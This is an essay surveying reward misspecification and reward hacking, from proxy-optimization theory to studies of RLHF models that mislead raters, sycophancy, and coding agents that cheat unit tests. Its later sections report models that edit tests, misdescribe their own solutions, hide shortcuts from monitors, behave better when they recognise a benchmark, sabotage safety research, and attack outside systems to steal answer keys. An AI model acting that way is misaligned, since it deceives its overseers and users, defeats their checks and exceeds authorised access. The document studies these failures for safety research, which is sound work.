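Optimizing any fixed score that omits something the person values will eventually push their welfare below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses, if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

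Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the community's well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the score. In their simulation, total value rises, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same happens when the score uses any other pair of attributes.

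They also study two remedies that don't require a more accurate score. One is to stop the assistant from changing anything its score leaves out. If checking stayed at two hours, the assistant would stop at eight hours of writing, with a true value of 2.77. The other is for the person to keep changing the score. At eight hours of writing and two of checking, a little more checking is worth four times as much as the same amount of extra writing. If the person switched the score to checking and stopped the assistant at five hours each, the true value would reach 3.22, the best possible.

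In their model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. But the person has to know how much each attribute matters at every step, and the robot must not change the world faster than the person can respond. New labels would not help if the people providing them still never look up the facts.

### How rarely an incomplete proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that can never mislead. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

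proxy score of π < proxy score of π′, but true reward of π > true reward of π′

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its score can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because any gain in the proxy score is at least as large as the loss from neglecting the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2).

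The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Its proxy score and its true reward are both 0.1. Another policy always cleans the kitchen, which gives it a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If policies can include any amount of randomness, an unhackable proxy must either rank them all exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The result still holds when restricted to policies with nearly the best proxy score, or to policies with almost no randomness. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so ruling out random policies is a hard way to avoid the result.

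If the list of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies usually exist. Skalse and colleagues' original theorem required only two policies that behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require policies that differ in more than one direction. Two policies are not enough because, if their true rewards are unequal, any proxy that distinguishes between them must rank them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way.

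Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and a reward for everything else people value will always be hackable with respect to each other. A robot rewarded only for washing dishes may therefore act against those other values. The researchers suggest using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting, then validating those policies before deployment.

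They acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if a policy with a low proxy score would do something wonderful, even if training would never find that policy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition "clearly too restrictive". The earlier argument in three inequalities is also less strict. A proxy that is always within e of the true value can rank many pairs of policies wrongly, yet optimizing it loses at most 2e of true value. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee for incomplete proxies, but it doesn't show that they usually fail.

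### Wrong formulas and more capable agents

To see how often they do fail, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Each reward was a formula that the computer calculated exactly, so the flaws lay in what the researchers had chosen to reward. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

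| Kind of flaw | Example from traffic | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right goals with the wrong importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope: measuring only part of the area or period that matters | Speed near the merge only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

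Nine cases are too few to show which kind is worst. But four of the nine flawed rewards did no clear harm, so an imperfect reward is often good enough.

Pan and colleagues trained policies of very different sizes on each reward. Larger policies typically got a higher proxy score but, in five cases, a lower true reward. In the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small policies let their cars merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Policies above a certain size blocked the ramp instead, a behavior that Laidlaw and colleagues later tried to prevent.

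These sudden changes make the problem hard to foresee. Someone who had tested only the smaller policies would have seen the flawed reward working well, and extending the trend would not have predicted the collapse. In the Atari game, longer training also lowered the true reward after an initial improvement, and in the traffic simulation, finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered it even though the proxy score stayed about the same.

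Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on who defines the true objective. The proxy measured the health risk of low blood sugar, while the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger policies reduced the health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure, though a patient with good insurance might consider it a success.

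They also tested the 2021 agenda's second remedy, anomaly detection. Each detector compared an unknown policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked and found acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and with only 10 to 23 policies per task, even the good results are uncertain.

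Pan and colleagues suggest using better detectors during training to discourage unwanted behavior. The policy would then optimize against the detector as well, so the detector would need to be adversarially robust. Correcting for a wrong reward in this way can therefore create a robustness problem even when the original problem wasn't one of robustness.

### When the raters are fooled

In RLHF, the labels come from people, who can be wrong in ways a policy can learn to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks that have known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

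The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitated how the evaluators checked code in a pilot study. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

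| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, and the models had mostly become better at defending wrong ones. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In programming, they wrote code that was hard to read, so the evaluators relied on running their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set,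 compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

The evaluators weren't getting lazy, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models answered correctly more often and misled the evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

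The programming result fits the robustness framing especially poorly. The two-test reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, and the evaluators' judgments correlated with one another at 0.63, so the reward was almost as good a stand-in for a human judge as another human judge. Its main defect was that it checked too little, which was also true of the evaluators. As with the simulated claw, adversarial training with the same judges would probably have missed many of the errors.

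A monitoring tool called a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did no better. Earlier researchers had used one to catch a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues' probe was hardly better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

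The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters. Its evaluators were skilled but not leading experts, and they worked under short time limits. More time or better tools might have helped them. But users who click a thumbs-up button usually spend much less than three minutes deciding.

### Sycophancy

The best-known case from a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and withdrew on April 28 because the model had started to praise and agree with almost anything. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful.

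According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward overpowered the main rewards in training. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users who tried it in a comparison preferred it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

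This looks more like misspecified intent than a reward model error, since real users also liked the new version. They liked each answer at the time, but that doesn't mean they wanted an assistant that agrees with everything. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two causes, though, and the reward model may have exaggerated what users liked.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training can make a policy more sycophantic even when the reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly. They assume unlimited data and study prompts in which the user holds a false belief. With a weak optimizer, sycophancy increases whenever answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that correct them. The average reward is higher exactly when raters favor the agreeing answers, as measured by average log-odds.

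A small preference is enough. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and that the starting model agrees half the time. The odds in favor of agreeing are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry model puts the two scores ln 1.5 apart, or about 0.41. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by

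e^(0.41/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy agrees 60% of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.2 it agrees 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 98%. Although the reward model has learned the raters' mild preference perfectly, optimization can make the policy agree almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. These reward models presumably had errors of their own, so we can't attribute the whole 30% to 40% to the raters.

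In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that raters are the main cause. They measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three large collections of human choices. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the first collection, 8.6 in the second and only 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, for example when the user was right.

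The exceptions suggest that the direction of the difference can depend on how researchers collect judgments and from whom. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in favor of agreeable answers in data from Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against them in a five-country dataset designed to study diverse values.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A weak average preference can still have large effects after strong optimization, as in the 60% example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that data full of correct claims may reward agreement because the claims are correct, yet still teach a model to reward agreement in general. That would be the kind of reward-model error that hardening is meant to fix.

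They found two other sources of sycophancy. One was the instructions that developers give to language-model judges. Training a small model against judges told to emphasize values such as supportiveness and empathy, rather than play them down, raised its rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The other, unrelated to training, was placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised the rate by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

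Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In theory, this is the smallest change that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. But it requires a program that detects even implied endorsement, and the policy could learn to evade that program too.

### Do human values have adversarial examples?

In these cases the raters were rushed, or their immediate reactions differed from what they wanted overall. More time, expertise or care would have improved the labels. Some people who think about AI safety suspect a deeper problem, that human values may have adversarial examples too.

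One argument compares human judgment to image classifiers, which are accurate on ordinary pictures but make strange mistakes on others. Human judgment also developed under a limited range of conditions, so people's sense of what is good may be reliable only in a small fraction of possible situations. In the rest it could be close to random, and a powerful optimizer might find situations or arguments that people would approve of for no good reason. On this view, cults and conspiracy theories are examples of people exploiting one another's weaknesses, and an AI system could search for such weaknesses much harder than any cult leader.

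Skeptics answer that people can reason explicitly as well as react. Someone who feels drawn to a strange conclusion can stop, feel confused and think it over, which an image classifier can't do. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very unlike the ones humans evolved in, while adversarial pictures fool classifiers with tiny changes to familiar images. Others reply that intuition and reasoning can both go wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and that some false arguments are extremely persuasive.

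A more philosophical objection is that if a person's values are the standard, it seems they can't be wrong. Those who worry about the problem reply that a reaction produced by manipulation, or by a situation nobody can make sense of, shouldn't count as the person's real values.

Nobody has tested this with experiments like those on reward models, and even people who accept the basic point disagree about how urgent it is. But if it is right, adversarial training has a problem that better raters can't fully solve. It depends on finding strange inputs and asking people for the correct label, and people's answers would be least trustworthy on the strangest inputs.

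### When hardening hides real differences

Hardening can also introduce new errors. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) questioned the assumption that a small enough change to a picture doesn't change its correct label. They looked for the reverse of the usual adversarial example, a change to the picture that alters what people see in it but not the classifier's output.

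A robust classifier can miss a small change that alters the correct label. In one experiment, altering 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but classifiers hardened against small changes still labeled it a 3.

Their most striking result concerns a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test pictures, even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the range from black to white. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The guarantee still held, but the original label was no longer correct. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the pictures altered by a program. It agreed on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

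The more robust a classifier was by the usual measure, the more often it disagreed with people about these pictures. Even classifiers made robust to much smaller changes did worse on these pictures than ordinary classifiers. The experiments covered only simple handwritten digits, because no one had achieved strong robustness on other pictures at the time.

The same thing could happen to a reward model. Methods that harden it against rewording or small shifts in its internal representation of words rely on the assumption that these changes barely affect the answer's quality, which is usually true. But a tiny edit, such as changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 or deleting the word "not", can make good advice dangerous. A reward model that had learned to ignore small edits might score both versions alike, and tests that check only for stable scores would count this as a success.

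It would help to have a distance measure that is always large for changes that matter and small for changes that don't. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could correctly label any new picture by finding the nearest labeled example.

### What a "fully robust" proxy assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues address these problems in the 2021 agenda, in separate discussions of value learning and value clarification. They call for models of wellbeing that don't copy people's cognitive biases, and models that can tell clear moral cases from contested ones. They also propose building systems that can reason about philosophy at an expert level, perhaps starting with philosophy olympiad questions, and that can find flaws in proxies people have put into words. A model of wellbeing that doesn't copy these biases could help with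 sycophancy, but its developers would need a source of information besides raters' immediate choices.

The sufficiency claim can also hold in all the cases above if "fully robust" means agreement with people's true values and not just with the labels. None of the proxies in this section would qualify. The writing score doesn't measure fact-checking, and the thumbs-up reward doesn't measure what users would want on reflection.

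But building or testing such a proxy requires already having much of what it is supposed to provide. To find an error, someone has to compare the proxy's score with the right one. If the only available judges never check facts, they will certify the writing score as fully robust. If some judge is right about every input, developers could in principle optimize for that judge's verdicts instead of the proxy's score. Similarly, a perfect measure of distance between pictures would already solve the task of labeling them.

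A robust reward model would be very valuable even if training it requires a reliable judge, because such a judge can be too slow or expensive to use throughout training. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of people working without a time limit had established the correct answers, but having them judge millions of new ones would cost too much. A robust reward model could extend a limited number of their judgments to everything a policy writes. But for questions on which no judge is reliable at any price, adversarial training has no correct labels to use.

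## Is an AI agent that cheats its tests a robustness failure?

Programming and mathematics seem to avoid the problem of unreliable judges, because a computer can check much of the work. Since 2024, developers have trained models heavily on such tasks. In a typical coding task, the model writes a program, and *unit tests* run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The model gets a reward if every test passes. The tests are the proxy, and they are ordinary code, so the model has no reward model to exploit.

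Models cheat such tests anyway. Whether this counts as a robustness failure depends partly on which rule the tests are measured against. The earlier equation split a proxy's error into its error in reproducing a rule and the rule's own error. If the tests are themselves the rule, they run exactly as the programmer wrote them, so the whole error is misspecified intent, as with the cobras. If the rule is the written instructions for the task, the tests are an imperfect copy of it, and a cheat that passes is much like a bad answer that a reward model overrates. Counting the instructions as the rule seems more natural, since they usually make clear enough what the user wants.

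But the agent can read those instructions too, so there are two possible explanations for its cheating. The fault may lie in the grader, which has holes that developers should find and patch. Or it may lie in what the model has learned to pursue, since the model can tell what the user wanted and does something else.

### What o3 said about its own cheating

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported runs in which models exploited a task's automatic scoring and skipped the intended work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR attributed the gap to the model being able to see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. This fits the faulty-grader explanation well, because flaws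 in a scoring function are much easier to find when the model can see it.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploits had been in line with the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. So o3 could recognize the exploit as unwanted, but that doesn't prove it considered the user's wishes while it worked. Reasoning written during a task is more direct evidence. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces passages of such reasoning, one ending "Let's hack," from OpenAI models in training.

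These models can apparently manipulate a proxy on purpose, which Gao and colleagues had judged their 2022 models too weak to do.

A separate set of tests, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, compared five models in four scenarios, three of them adapted from other evaluators' work. Here too o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge was a single language model with a single prompt, so small differences between models may not mean much.

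In all of these evaluations, the models had finished training and received no reward for a high score, so they had apparently learned the behavior during training. Fixing flaws in an evaluation's scoring makes the evaluation more accurate, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned to look for such flaws.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Cheating is hard to count when somebody has to decide which solutions are honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks from two standard benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, if a function should return 4 for some input, a changed test may require 5. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it.

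The agents' instructions give priority to the written specification and forbid changing the tests, so an agent that follows them should score zero, and every pass counts as cheating. There are 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks in large, real codebases, each in both versions. Zhong and colleagues tried the known correct solution and an empty one on the codebase tasks, and removed any task that either one passed.

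GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks in large codebases but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because even cheating in a large codebase requires some understanding of the code.

The most useful results concern what lowers the rate. The table gives rates for the conflicting version.

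| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Large codebases | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Large codebases | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 | Large codebases | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3 | Large codebases | 49% | 12% |

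Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which brought cheating close to zero. This result is the clearest support for the faulty-grader explanation. However, hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating and where seeing the tests helps. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but models could still cheat in other ways.

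Neither change in the table alters the tests, so the grader's robustness stays the same by any measure. Yet GPT-5's cheating rate on short problems fell from 92% to 1%. Flaws in a grader therefore can't fully explain how often a model exploits them.

Some of this cheating may have come from confusion about what the user wanted. The loosest instructions told the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that chose the tests may have wrongly guessed that they mattered more to the user. The strictest instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and on short problems GPT-5 almost always complied. But GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the large codebase tasks under similarly strict instructions, so confusion is probably not the main cause there.

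Another cause of the cheating may be that the agent normally couldn't stop. It had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, and after each failed attempt it received a message about the failed tests. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. When GPT-5 and o3 could end the task by flagging it for a person, they mostly stopped cheating, while Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. This option is easy to provide, and for some models it apparently works better than telling them again not to cheat.

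### Newer models

Cheating rates have fallen since then, at least on tests designed to measure them. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report issued with the model, includes results on impossible coding tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on that card, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when instructed not to. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. The instruction therefore reduced cheating by nearly half in the newer model but by only a sixth in the older one.

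In November 2026, newer models did better still on HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark whose tasks tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two tasks.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) casts doubt on that apparent improvement. peralice took a task on which the model did cheat and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that had exploitable flaws nobody had planted. Some of its HoneyBench solutions had looked honest at first because the model described them inaccurately.

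This was a couple of days' work on very few tasks, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the result is right, a low score on a cheating benchmark may partly reflect a model's ability to recognize the benchmark. Developers who use the cheating rate to choose between models or training methods are also optimizing a proxy.

Even the strongest models can cheat despite instructions not to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in early 2026 in which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that an Anthropic agent in this study cheated on a task even though the programmer had told it not to use workarounds.

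### Searching for holes and patching them

If the faulty-grader explanation is right, developers should treat tests the way the 2021 agenda treats learned proxies. They should have a strong model search for ways to cheat, fix each flaw it finds, and repeat the search. In some ways this should work better with code than with a reward model. After its developers trained it against one trick, KataGo often remained vulnerable to variations, whereas making a test file read-only blocks all edits to it.

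Using more tests also makes it easier to catch faulty programs. A program that gives the right output on 90% of inputs will pass 10 hidden tests on random inputs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but 50 such tests only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A program written only to satisfy the tests the model has seen would do far worse. But adding more tests that check only output won't make the score reflect security or readability.

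Agents have more freedom than a policy that only writes text, though. They often work on the same computer that runs the tests, so they may be able to tamper with the tests. Patching a test helps little if the agent can change the result it reports. The 2018 agenda on reward modeling treated such tampering as a separate problem from gaming a reward, but the two are hard to separate for coding agents.

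Developers also have many graders to patch. A large training run uses many environments, each with its own tasks and checks, and one overlooked flaw may reward cheating thousands of times. After several of its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic said it had renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage such behavior. It also said reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

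Developers can add a *monitor*, a language model that reads an agent's work and flags cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large codebases. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's claim that its change kept the program compatible with older code, although the change contradicted the task.

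A monitor is a learned grader, so penalizing whatever it flags brings back the original robustness problem, with the monitor as a second proxy to game. For example, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that after a training run accidentally penalized shortcuts that the model discussed openly in its reasoning, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

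### When the same cheat teaches different lessons

The strongest evidence for the other explanation is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models, and the model learned to cheat, as expected.

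The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and hid its aims when asked about them. When researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

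Ordinary RLHF fixed the model's misbehavior in conversations but not in programming tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining problem.

The researchers then varied whether the training instructions allowed cheating. When the instructions allowed it, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. When the instructions strictly forbade it, the other misbehavior increased. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already gives this kind of permission when training Claude, as a backstop for undetected cheating.

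This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had introduced it a month earlier for models that learn by imitating examples. In four such settings, asking for the bad behavior during training made models less likely to show it later, without much loss of the skills they were supposed to learn.

A small calculation shows why permission might matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is obliging, meaning that it does what its instructions say, and a 10% chance that it is unscrupulous. An unscrupulous model cheats 90% of the time whatever the instructions say. An observer who sees the model cheat can then work out how likely it is to be unscrupulous (the numbers are invented):

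| Instructions about cheating | Chance that an obliging model cheats | Chance that a model seen cheating is unscrupulous |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 90% | 10% |
| Not mentioned | 10% | 50% |
| Forbidden | 1% | 91% |

Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the idea is that it strengthens whatever in the model makes the rewarded behavior likely. A tendency to follow instructions is enough to produce the cheat if the instructions allow it, but if they forbid it, training has to strengthen a willingness to disobey. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi's commentary on the study, suggests that allowing the cheat in the instructions would work on people too, though probably not fully on a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

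The robustness framing can't explain this result. The model behaved differently elsewhere depending on whether its instructions allowed cheating, but the tests, their holes and the rewarded cheat were the same in both cases, so the proxy's error was too.

### How well does the result hold up?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 short coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The instructions again contained hints about how to cheat. Some models got only the hints, some also got permission to cheat, and a control group trained on a patched version of the environment that left no way to cheat.

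The researchers then tested the models for other misbehavior. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The researchers combined this test with nine other measures into a single score, in which higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had learned to cheat with permission scored lower, about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

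The patched environment also kept misbehavior low. A robust grader is therefore one way to prevent the spread, as we would expect if the faulty grader were the cause, and permission to cheat is another. But only the patch also stops the cheating, which matters because a user who asks for working code gains little from a model that games the tests, even with permission.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. They trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The models adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after they learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. So a model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. This is another reason to be careful with o3's ten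 answers to METR.

There are other doubts about inoculation. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A model that behaves well in the usual tests might still misbehave in situations that resemble its training.

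### A goal or a habit?

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. They think a real training run could plausibly produce a similar model if the developer hadn't worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, cheated in training. In later simulated cybersecurity tests, it attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

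The same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no signs that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or seek reward beyond the current task. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the model did sabotage safety research. Models that cheat in training can evidently learn different behaviors from it, and nobody can yet reliably predict which ones a model will learn.

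Hacker-Opus resembles the boy in the earlier example who cares only about his mother's ratings. It looks for whatever the grader will accept, even in situations unlike those it trained on. If developers patch one grader, such a model will look for flaws in the next. Normal behavioral tests would reveal little, because the model behaves well when cheating wouldn't raise its score.

But some cheating may not come from a goal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of what looks like success-seeking in current models is closer to an ingrained habit. Claude Opus, for instance, can agree that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success and then keep making them, which a model whose goal was to please that user would not do.

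A habit should persist even when it no longer earns reward, as the exaggerated claims do, while a model with a goal should try new behavior when its old way of earning reward stops working. Hacker-Opus behaved more like a model with a goal, at least within a single task. But its training was deliberately bad, so it shows what reward hacking can produce, not what most deployed models are like. Training in patched environments might be enough to remove a habit, but it might only teach a model with a goal which exploits no longer work.
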